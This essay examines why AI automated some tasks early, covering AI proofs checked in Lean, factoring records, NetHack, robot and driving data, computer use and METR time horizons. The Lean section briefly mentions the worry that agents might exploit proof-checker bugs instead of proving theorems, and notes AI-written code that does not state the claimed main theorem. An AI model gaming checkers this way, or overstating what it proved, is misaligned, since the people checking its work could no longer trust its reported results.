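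On November 24, OpenAI posted a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The 57-page paper comes with machine-checked proofs, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, but OpenAI did not disclose how much computing or human steering the work took. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, writes that many of the recent AI results concern questions he had posed or studied.

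Four days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

#### Why nine in ten problems held out

The October model made no publishable progress on about nine in ten of the problems. All the problems are in mathematics, so differences in data between fields can't explain which ones it solved. Specialties within mathematics differ in how much people have written about them, but the most likely explanation is that most of the problems were too hard for a few hours' work. The pass-rate calculation shows why even a perfect check can't help a model that almost never succeeds.

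However, difficulty for the model may not be the same as difficulty for people. Nobody had solved these problems, so there are no human times to compare, and a problem's fame is a poor substitute for measuring difficulty. Leech and colleagues report that the solved problems include 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI models rank highest. That is at least 18% of those top problems that OpenAI tried, about twice the success rate for the whole collection. The ranking may reflect importance more than difficulty, but the famous problems evidently weren't the last to be solved.

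The effort each result required is better evidence. One October paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more than three hours of computation. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a digest of the reactions, that the claimed proof of the full hypothesis took months of repeated work with an expert guiding Claude. Difficulty therefore still affects the order of automation, but extra computation and guidance can get a problem solved sooner.

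People were also bad at judging that difficulty in advance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in July forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one around 2035. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointing out that people had named this problem in advance as a test of advanced AI. The selection objection is therefore weaker here than for problems that became examples only after AI had solved them.

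The existing literature clearly helped. The paper on the 7/8 strip describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, begins with an idea for combining two very different arguments that had worked in a simpler setting. Alpöge found the right setting for the combination, and then Claude, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". One number theorist in Torres's digest thought that the proof drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A model trained on little mathematics would have been very unlikely to find the proof, however well its attempts could be checked.

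#### What the proof checker was for

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Proving theorems in Lean is therefore like playing a game, in that a program decides whether an attempt has succeeded. AlphaProof, one of the two programs behind DeepMind's result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned from the results of these checks.

But later models did not have to write in Lean. Scientific American reported that in 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad with proofs in ordinary prose that people graded. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team attributes the result to reinforcement learning methods that could work in many subjects. In May 2026, a model "trained for general reasoning" disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős about distances between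 points, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. For ten further results in August, OpenAI's model found the arguments and then translated them into Lean, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

OpenAI may still have used Lean for some training rewards. But these results suggest that graders that can judge prose, along with practice on questions with known answers, are enough to train a model to do research mathematics. This fits the broader claim about feedback, which allows imperfect checks.

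A perfect check matters more once the model has written the proof. In February 2026, OpenAI submitted ten prose proofs to a test called First Proof. OpenAI reported in *first proof submissions* (2026) that at least five were probably correct, and that it had first thought another was correct but later judged it wrong. OpenAI withdrew three papers from its October release because of a sign error, and 14 others needed repairs. An error can also spread from one paper to another. For instance, the paper on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release.

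The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the October papers came with some Lean code, and that the three withdrawn papers had none. Including code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

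Buzzard recommends asking four questions about a formal proof: whether its formal statement matches the one in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the checker. A person usually has to answer the first question. Buzzard's example is a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. For newer mathematics, the statement alone can take thousands of lines.

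Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean code because prose versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which referees would have needed years to read. Instead, dozens of people compiled the code within a day, and several independent checkers accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so there was little doubt about what the code proved.

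The proof checkers needed work first. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Breitner recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in them during 2026. Some people worried that an agent would exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen one do so unprompted, but wrote a new checker that was itself proved correct, and the community used it on the Riemann proof. Formal checking can also require powerful hardware. Buzzard had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile 13 million lines of AI-written code proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

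Models also had few formal proofs to learn from. The Riemann proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Models could still write it, presumably because they combined a large prose literature with programming skill and a checker that flagged mistakes. The strongest agents handled Brainfuck in much the same way.

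### Factoring large numbers

Factoring is even simpler to check than mathematics. RSA, a common encryption method, relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product. Training examples are also unlimited, because a computer can pick two primes, multiply them and record the answer. On a simple reading, both data claims predict early success at factoring.

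The public record for a general RSA challenge number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes the two records that followed. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used idle machines. They did the programming, a task with plenty of recorded examples, but did not find a better way to factor.

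The best public method for large numbers is the general number field sieve. Leaving out smaller factors, the work it takes to factor a number $N$ grows as

$$\exp\left(\left(\tfrac{64}{9}\right)^{1/3} (\ln N)^{1/3} (\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

By this formula, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much as an 896-bit one, so better hardware and software could make it feasible. But a 2,048-bit number, a common key size, takes about 35 billion times as much as an 896-bit one, so a faster program would hardly help.

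Worked examples and an automatic check help a model less with factoring than they appear to. The examples give a number's factors without showing how to find them. The check gives no partial credit, so a guess that is wrong only in its last digit scores the same as a random one. A model that practised on 2,048-bit numbers would therefore fail every time and learn nothing. It could practise on small numbers, but known methods already factor those, and nobody knows whether a general shortcut exists.

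Looking for a better algorithm is more promising, because it is ordinary mathematical research with a literature and partial results. AI has made progress on related questions. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from the October release, including a deterministic method for factoring polynomials over prime fields, but none includes a fast method for factoring whole numbers.

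Factoring is therefore a counterexample to verifier's law only if a fast method exists. Cryptographers have relied for decades on the assumption that none does, but nobody has proved it.

### NetHack

NetHack, first released in 1987, should be easier for AI than factoring because people do win it. The player explores a randomly generated dungeon, retrieves an amulet from the bottom and carries it out. Death is permanent, and a winning game usually takes tens of thousands of turns. In 2020, researchers released a version that programs can play very quickly and that scores them automatically.

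*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro et al., 2022) reports that bots with hand-written strategies beat neural networks by a large margin in the competition, and that no program came close to winning the game. Four years before the competition, AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go without using any human games.

A large archive of games didn't solve NetHack. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) introduced a collection of 1.5 million human games from a public server, but the recordings show only the screen, not the keys the players pressed. A program trained to imitate the players must first infer their actions. The collection also includes 100,000 games with keystrokes, but those were played by AutoAscend, the bot that won the competition. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) trained networks to imitate AutoAscend and found that larger networks and more data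 were not enough to match it, let alone to win the game, which AutoAscend itself did not do.

The score is flawed too, because a player can raise it by killing easy monsters near the entrance, which does little to help them reach the amulet. Winning would be a much better signal, but beginners almost never win, because they face the full dungeon every time rather than an opponent of their own strength.

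The game's length also makes it harder. Suppose a win takes 20,000 turns and a fatal mistake is equally likely on each. To win half its games, a player can make a fatal mistake on at most about one turn in 29,000. A Go player can make mistakes far more often than that and still beat an opponent who makes just as many.

Unlike the earlier networks, language models had been trained on the detailed guides that players publish, but this didn't help them much at first. *BALROG* (Paglieri et al., 2024) scored models on how far they got, using human games to estimate how much each stage of the dungeon counts towards a win. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged about 1.5%. Some models died from eating rotten food, although they could identify it as dangerous when asked.

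That result is two years old and predates the models that did well on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Those games also require exploration and a good memory, but they are much shorter than NetHack, and a mistake is rarely final. The NetHack result is therefore good evidence that archives and automatic scoring were not enough up to 2024, but poor evidence of what the best models can do now. If a current model won, that would suggest that better memory and general skill were responsible, because the archive and the score were already available in 2022.

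## Driving, robots and computer use: skills whose training data had to be made

A model can learn to program from the code programmers publish, because the code is the finished work. Driving a car, folding a shirt and clicking through a settings menu leave no such record. Until recently, hardly anyone recorded both what people saw while doing these tasks and how they moved in response, so developers who wanted AI to do them had to produce the data first. If the demonstration claim is right, AI should start late on these tasks and improve as the data arrive.

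### Why driving took so long

Ordinary driving is easy to record, but the situations that matter most for safety are rare. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers that puts the human rate of serious-injury crashes at 0.21 per million miles on the kinds of streets where its cars drive. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have such a crash about once in 400 years, and a company that recorded 1,000 of these drivers for a year would capture two or three. Engineers can stage or simulate dangerous situations, but only the ones they think of.

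Rare events also make feedback slow. If human drivers have serious crashes at random at a rate of $r$ per mile, a car that is equally dangerous has a probability of $e^{-rm}$ of covering $m$ miles without one. A crash-free record is convincing only when that probability is small. It falls to 5% at about $3/r$ miles, which is about 14 million miles for serious crashes. For an event that happens once in 100 million miles, the distance is about 300 million miles. If the developer then changes the software, the old record may no longer apply.

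Waymo dealt with the data shortage partly by deploying its cars before they could handle every situation. Remote operators help when a car meets something unfamiliar, and the company uses recordings from working cars to improve the system and teach it related skills. Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at Berkeley, calls this a data flywheel in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*. He has also heard that Waymo combines learning with conventional engineering, which relies on geometry and physics and needs far fewer examples.

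By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of serious-injury crashes was 95% lower. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but an outside study also found fewer crashes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, by the American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), that was 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had between 2021 and 2024, although Waymo did worse than people in Austin.

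Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have had problems. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, and that it says nobody was hurt. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Goldberg had named merging onto highways among the skills Waymo's flywheel made possible. Evidently the flywheel hadn't supplied enough examples of police closing a highway, or the system hadn't learned enough from them.

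Driving supports the demonstration claim only if we count examples of rare situations rather than hours of driving, and even then the explanation is incomplete. A teenager who has just passed a driving test has never seen a police roadblock on a freeway, but will usually stop at one. A shortage of examples held back driverless cars because their learning methods need far more examples than people do. Moravec and Erdil attribute that difference to evolution.

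### The 100,000-year gap

Robots that handle objects started with even less training data. Goldberg estimated in August 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model. The largest reported set of robot demonstrations held about one year of data and had taken slightly less than a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots as was used to train a chatbot would take about 100,000 years.

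The usual way to collect demonstrations is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that this is expensive because each hour of data takes a robot and an operator, who often can't feel what the robot is touching, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Developers of language models could start with around 300 trillion tokens of decent public text, but no similar stock of data exists for robots.

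Goldberg doubted that online video and simulation, two cheaper sources of data, could fill the gap soon. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but software struggles to recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture. Simulators work well for robots that walk or fly, but less well for robots that grip things, because tiny errors in friction or shape can decide whether a robot holds a glass or drops it. Some roboticists are more hopeful, and OPB's *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (2025) quotes Pulkit Agrawal of MIT in favour of simulation. A later test, GAUGE, supports Goldberg's caution. It compared three physics simulators with measured movements in 14 families of tasks, and none was accurate across all of them. The largest errors came from sudden contact, fast-moving cloth and soft objects, according to the newsletter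 article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*.

The weak point in the 100,000-year figure is its assumption that collection never speeds up. The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* starts from a similar gap and tries to close it on paper:

1. A language model of 2023 trained on two trillion tokens. A robot that recorded ten useful tokens a second around the clock would need more than 6,000 years to match it.
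2. Robots break down and repeat themselves, so the post raises this to 70,000 robot-years.
3. A fleet of 1,000 varied robots cuts the wait to 70 years.
4. Each year of robot data comes with ten years of simulation and ten of human video. The post divides by ten twice and arrives at 0.7 years, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars.

The last step overestimates how much data the sources provide together. One year of robot data plus ten of simulation and ten of video makes 21 years of data, not 100, so the wait would be 3.3 years unless the sources make one another more valuable. That is still far less than 100,000 years. The post also concedes that robots may need far more data about physical contact, which video and simulation supply worst.

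Companies have since collected data much faster than Goldberg's projection assumed. The robotics company Generalist reported 270,000 hours of object-handling data in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, and half a million hours for its next model, GEN-1. Others turned to egocentric video, which people film from their own point of view while they work. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a million-hour collection, of which NVIDIA has released a tenth.

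| Data set | Date | Hours | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperation set Goldberg knew of | August 2025 | about 8,800 | Robots under human control |
| Generalist, GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | Object handling in homes, warehouses and workplaces |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | April 2026 | 500,000 | Real-world physical activity |
| JD, JoyAI-RA 0.5 | August 2026 | 53,000 and 8,000 | Human video and robot demonstrations |
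| Dyna Robotics, DYNA-2 | August 2026 | more than 1,000,000 | Egocentric human video |
| NVIDIA, Human-1M | November 2026 | 1,000,000 | Egocentric video with head and hand tracking |

A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours. If human video counts, the ratio between the two kinds of data fell from 100,000 to 1 to less than 900 to 1 in 15 months. But an hour of human video is less useful than an hour of robot data. As O'Shei points out, it doesn't record the forces on a robot's joints, touch or the limits of a particular gripper. Tracking the hands makes it easier to convert a person's movements into a robot's, but it doesn't supply this missing information.

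Hours are also a poor unit because they don't measure how varied the data is. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, had already collected 22 years of data from package-sorting machines, many times the size of the largest teleoperation set. That data didn't produce a general-purpose robot, because the machines did much the same thing all day.

### What the extra hours bought

Several teams have measured how training on more human video affects a robot model. The cleanest comparison is *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), which trained versions of one model on 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of human video, keeping the amount of robot data, the number of training steps and the demonstrations for the final tasks the same. Success on four real tasks rose with each increase in video. With 20 trials per task, chance could explain much of the difference between neighbouring versions, but if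 the video made no difference, all five scores would rise in order only about once in 120 tries.

*EgoScale* (2026) covers a wider range, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting human movements by about the same amount, and performance on a real robot improved as the error fell. Human video wasn't sufficient by itself, though. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) notes that the method also used matched recordings of people and robots doing the same things, followed by further training on robot data.

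Dyna Robotics tested the longest range. It trained DYNA-2 on human video alone, then gave it some robot data for 14 tasks.

| Hours of human video | Average success on 14 tasks | Success at turning a key in a lockbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% |

The average rose gradually while one skill appeared suddenly, much as the quantization model predicts. However, Dyna designed, ran and scored these tests itself, and it has not released its model. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, also studied the effect of adding human video, using between a tenth and all of its collection. Its scores were still rising at about 53,000 hours. Neither company found a point where more video stopped helping, although JD tested a much narrower range.

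A robot can learn to turn a key without a million hours of video. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, had already shown a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door. Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works* that the company collected less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks in that series, with an average success rate of about 52%. The company hadn't shown that the robot could open other locks. The two results suggest that a small amount of data can teach a robot to open one lock, but that handling keys in general may take far more.

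Rivière and Denain reviewed robots' abilities for Epoch AI in February 2026 and found this limit almost everywhere. Robots could deliver food, carry goods around warehouses, and pick up thousands of kinds of objects in warehouses designed for robots. Most other handling was still at the research stage. Folding laundry and tidying were the household tasks closest to real use, and also the ones that developers had shown robots could do in unfamiliar homes with unfamiliar objects. No robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a PC. Generalist had announced three months earlier that robotics was "no longer limited by data", but the review suggests that robotics was still short of varied data, or of methods that learn more from the data it had.

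Data availability explains the order of progress within robotics better than evolutionary age does. Walking and grasping are both ancient skills, but robots learned to get around first. Simulators reproduce walking well, but not grasping, so a robot can practise walking millions of times without breaking anything. Part of the lead exists simply because a delivery robot mostly has to avoid touching things.

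Handling objects also lacks an automatic check, since a camera image has no label showing whether a shirt is properly folded. Demonstrations can provide a check as well as examples, if a model is trained on recordings of them to estimate how much time remains before a task is finished. The recordings' timestamps provide the labels, so nobody has to judge the robot's work. A system called RynnValue learned to make these estimates from more than 7,000 hours of recordings, and *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that its feedback raised a robot's success rate from 52.5% to 72.5%.

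### Learning to use a computer

Computer use means operating ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It is a useful comparison with robotics because the AI needs no body and a mistake in a test breaks nothing. Evolution can't have prepared people for menus and spreadsheets, although it did prepare them to make sense of what they see.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test of computer use. It has 369 tasks in real applications, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, and a script checks the final state of the machine. People completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model 12%. Epoch AI gives a median time of about 112 seconds for people and notes that the leading system in 2025, UI-TARS-1.5, scored 42.5%. At the time, other models could already do some software tasks that take a programmer an hour, so difficulty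 for people is a poor explanation for the delay in computer use.

Epoch AI expected OSWorld scores above 85% by the end of 2025, which was too optimistic. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. That was slightly above the human score, up from a sixth of it about two years earlier.

The web is full of instructions for using software, but it has few recordings that pair each screen with the click that followed. The NetHack archive likewise had screens but no keystrokes. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected such recordings for computer use by giving people a tool that captured their screens and actions, and gathered more than 22,000 tasks on three operating systems. Other developers bought practice environments, such as the website replicas that Barber and Denain described. In these, an agent could fill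 in a form wrongly thousands of times, restarting from the same state, without placing real orders or disturbing real customers.

Driving and computer use both began with few suitable recordings, but computer use caught up much faster. One reason is probably that computer use can be practised safely and repeatedly, which supports the feedback claim. Another is that work on computer use started with models that could already read, plan and recognise images, while most of the work on driverless cars was done before such models were available. We can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

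Passing OSWorld doesn't mean a model can take over office work. Epoch AI uses email as an example. A model can write a good reply, but it may not know what two colleagues agreed over lunch or whether the user wants the job on offer. Somebody has to record this information in each workplace and keep it up to date, so a company can't buy it once and train every future model on it. People may also reasonably object to having their conversations recorded.

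### Data follows the money

The data for driving, robots and computer use exist because somebody paid for them, which makes it hard to separate the effect of data on the order of automation from the effect of investment. Companies that buy data for a field also spend more there on engineers, computing power and equipment, so the field could be automated early even if the data contributed little.

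Controlled experiments address part of this objection. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* kept the number of training steps and the robot data fixed, so more spending on those can't explain its gains. The early successes in text and proteins are also better evidence for the data claim than any recent success with purchased data, because investors in AI didn't choose which of those records would exist. The biologists who built up the Protein Data Bank and most people who wrote on the web were not trying to train an AI.

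The objection matters more for forecasts. A shortage may mean that a field's data are hard to make, or that nobody has wanted them yet. Few people have published Brainfuck programs because few have a use for them. Robot data were scarce in 2025 for both reasons, and the supply grew quickly once investors became interested. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Generalist alone had raised more than $500 million by June 2026, though only part of that will have been spent on data.

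Cheaper equipment also helped create a market for robot training data. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* traces a wave of data-collecting startups to two research projects, ALOHA and UMI. ALOHA is a set of low-cost arms for teleoperation, and UMI uses handheld grippers that let people record demonstrations without a robot. Some newer suppliers need little more than a camera. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, describes Memories.ai, a startup that has gig workers film themselves doing physical work. The company says its customers include three frontier AI labs. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, one of the larger suppliers, collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in one year.

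For language models and computer use, the best public figures still come from Barber and Denain's interviews. At $200 to $2,000 per training task, $1 billion of the yearly spending that Anthropic had discussed would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. That is a lot of practice for a few valuable kinds of work, but spread evenly over thousands of occupations, it would come to a few hundred tasks each at the higher price. Buyers will probably spend most of the money on tasks for well-paid computer work.

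Customers can also pay for data without intending to. *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)* argues that a company should sell robots that people operate remotely, then use the recordings to automate them. Tesla similarly sold cars that people drove before it could automate the driving. If customers cover the operators' wages, the data cost nothing extra. The supply could then grow very fast. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If a tenth of those robots each recorded 2,000 useful hours a year, they would add 3.2 million hours annually, more than any collection in the table. But the robots would have to be useful enough for customers to buy while people still operate them.

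### What an hour costs

If money can create data, forecasters might do better to track the cost of making data than the amount that already exists. NVIDIA's release gives a sense of the sums. An industry expert quoted by EconoTimes, which doesn't name its source, put the cost of filming at about 100 yuan an hour and the cost of preparing the footage for training at 500 to 700 yuan. The total is 600 to 800 yuan, or about $86 to $114 at seven yuan to the dollar. At those prices:

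| Amount of video | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's public release | 100,000 | $9 million to $11 million |
| NVIDIA's full collection | 1,000,000 | $86 million to $114 million |
| Goldberg's 100,000 years | 877 million | $75 billion to $100 billion |

One anonymous estimate is weak evidence, and NVIDIA may have paid much more or less. Still, the cost is more informative than the gap in years, because nobody can wait 100,000 years but investors could raise $75 billion if they expected a large enough return. Preparing the footage costs five to seven times as much as filming it, so AI that labels video could cut the price far more than lower wages for the people who film. Xiaomi already uses a model to label its recordings.

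A forecaster needs to know how many hours of data a task requires as well as the price of each hour. Dyna's average rose by eight percentage points between 100,000 and a million hours. At the prices above, the extra 900,000 hours would cost $77 million to $103 million, or roughly $10 million to $13 million per point. The previous tenfold increase in hours raised the average by 17 points and would have cost about a tenth as much.

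The number of hours also rises with the difficulty of the task, which is the main reply to the suggestion that forecasters should track costs. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured the effect in a simulator. One of their tasks was to put a square peg into a square hole. They varied the gap between the two from 10 millimetres down to 4, trained a standard learning method on different numbers of demonstrations, and fitted two laws. The first says that the failure rate falls as a power of the number of demonstrations, $N$:

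$$1 - \text{success rate} \propto N^{a}$$

For the peg, $a$ was −0.72 with a 10-millimetre gap and −0.19 with a 4-millimetre one. To halve the failures, a developer therefore needs about 2.6 times as many demonstrations for the loose peg and 38 times as many for the tighter one. The second law gives the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed success rate at precision $P$, measured here by the size of the gap:

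$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

The numbers $m$ and $n$ come from the fit, and $c$ is the finest precision the system can reach. As the gap shrinks towards $c$, which was 2.35 millimetres for the peg, the number of demonstrations grows without limit. A 20% drop in the price of an hour of data makes little difference to a developer who needs 38 times as many hours.

This brings difficulty back into the forecast, but as difficulty for the robot rather than for people. Most adults would find a 4-millimetre gap hardly any harder than a 10-millimetre one. The limit also depends on the equipment. Adding a camera to the robot's wrist or using better demonstrations lowered $c$, so a developer close to the limit should add a camera before collecting more data. Industrial robots with conventional control methods can achieve high precision without demonstrations if the parts are always in the same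 place. These experiments took place in simulation, with one training run for each combination of data and precision, and the exact exponents may not hold for real robots.

Earlier training can lower the cost of learning a new task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that had trained for more than eight months on recordings of physical activity. Shown a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, it succeeded at ten new tasks 59% of the time on average. After brief training on five minutes of data per task, it reached 83%. Five minutes of data would cost less than $10 at the prices above, and Generalist concludes that the cost of adapting to a new task becomes negligible after enough pretraining. The tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, and the company ran the tests itself. A robot that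 fails one time in six still needs somebody to watch it. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that removing those failures may cost far more than the first five minutes of data.

A useful cost forecast therefore needs the price of an hour of data, the reliability the job demands, and a curve showing how failures fall as a model that already has the relevant general skills is trained on more data. Developers can estimate the curve from small training runs, as Xu and colleagues did, before paying for the full data set. They can't estimate it from the amount of data that already exists. Judged by that amount, general-purpose robots looked 100,000 years away in August 2025, and driving looked easier than it was because the millions of miles on record contained so few of the situations that cause crashes.

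## Comparisons across many tasks and occupations

Famous cases such as driving, Go and protein folding can't show how often a rule holds. Several groups have instead compared large numbers of tasks, each applying the same procedure to every task it studied. Some measured what AI systems can do, some rated what AI should be able to learn, and some looked at what people use AI for.

### Nine benchmarks on one scale

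A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first measured it on software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended it to nine existing benchmarks in other fields.

| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
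| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months |

Computer use had a horizon 50 times shorter than software's, a gap of 5.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that put it a little under two years behind, which agrees with METR's own estimate. Driving has instead improved more slowly. At 0.6 doublings a year, a system improves about 3.5-fold in three years, compared with 512-fold at one doubling every four months. METR used the time between failures for Tesla and success rates for the other fields, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

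The gap between software and computer use again counts against the difficulty view, but the feedback claim alone does not easily explain it either. OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, uses a script to check every result, as the software benchmarks do. OSWorld's developers attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which fits a shortage of recordings that pair screens with actions. It fits Erdil's evolutionary account about as well, because people are very good at seeing a button and hitting it.

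The benchmarks can't properly test the feedback claim, for much the same reason that Wei's evidence can't. METR warned that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily raise their models' scores through reinforcement learning. Researchers may also build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. METR noted that management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that the nine benchmarks mostly leave out.

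The time a task takes people also predicted model failure well in some fields and badly in others. On a competitive programming benchmark, models failed more often on harder questions, which also took people longer. A video's length had little effect on whether models could answer questions about it. When METR ran a small model on 3,000 video questions, even the length of the relevant clips made no clear difference. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer.

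#### Updates in 2026

In January 2026, METR published a note by a main author on the original time-horizon paper, who thought readers were overstating its precision. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The note also warns that anything a computer can grade can become a training environment, so testers who want computer-graded tasks that don't exaggerate the models' abilities have to build more realistic environments than the labs do.

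By May, the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Its results also show that the time a task takes people only partly explains whether a model can do it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length were all that mattered, it should have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Some other property separates the tasks it can do from the ones it can't. That property could be data availability, but METR's figures don't identify it.

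Statisticians have found further problems with the scale, mostly affecting individual horizons and not the trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

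The most relevant result for the difficulty view comes from Fithian's (2026) reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which didn't assume that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. So even within software, a tenfold increase in human time doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

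METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and included longer tasks and some that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, models kept improving exponentially in some areas but were weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

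The feedback claim predicts this pattern, and METR looked for it in work that is hard to grade automatically, which most benchmark developers avoid. However, the sample is small. Separating feedback from difficulty would require matching the judgment tasks with coding tasks that people find equally hard.

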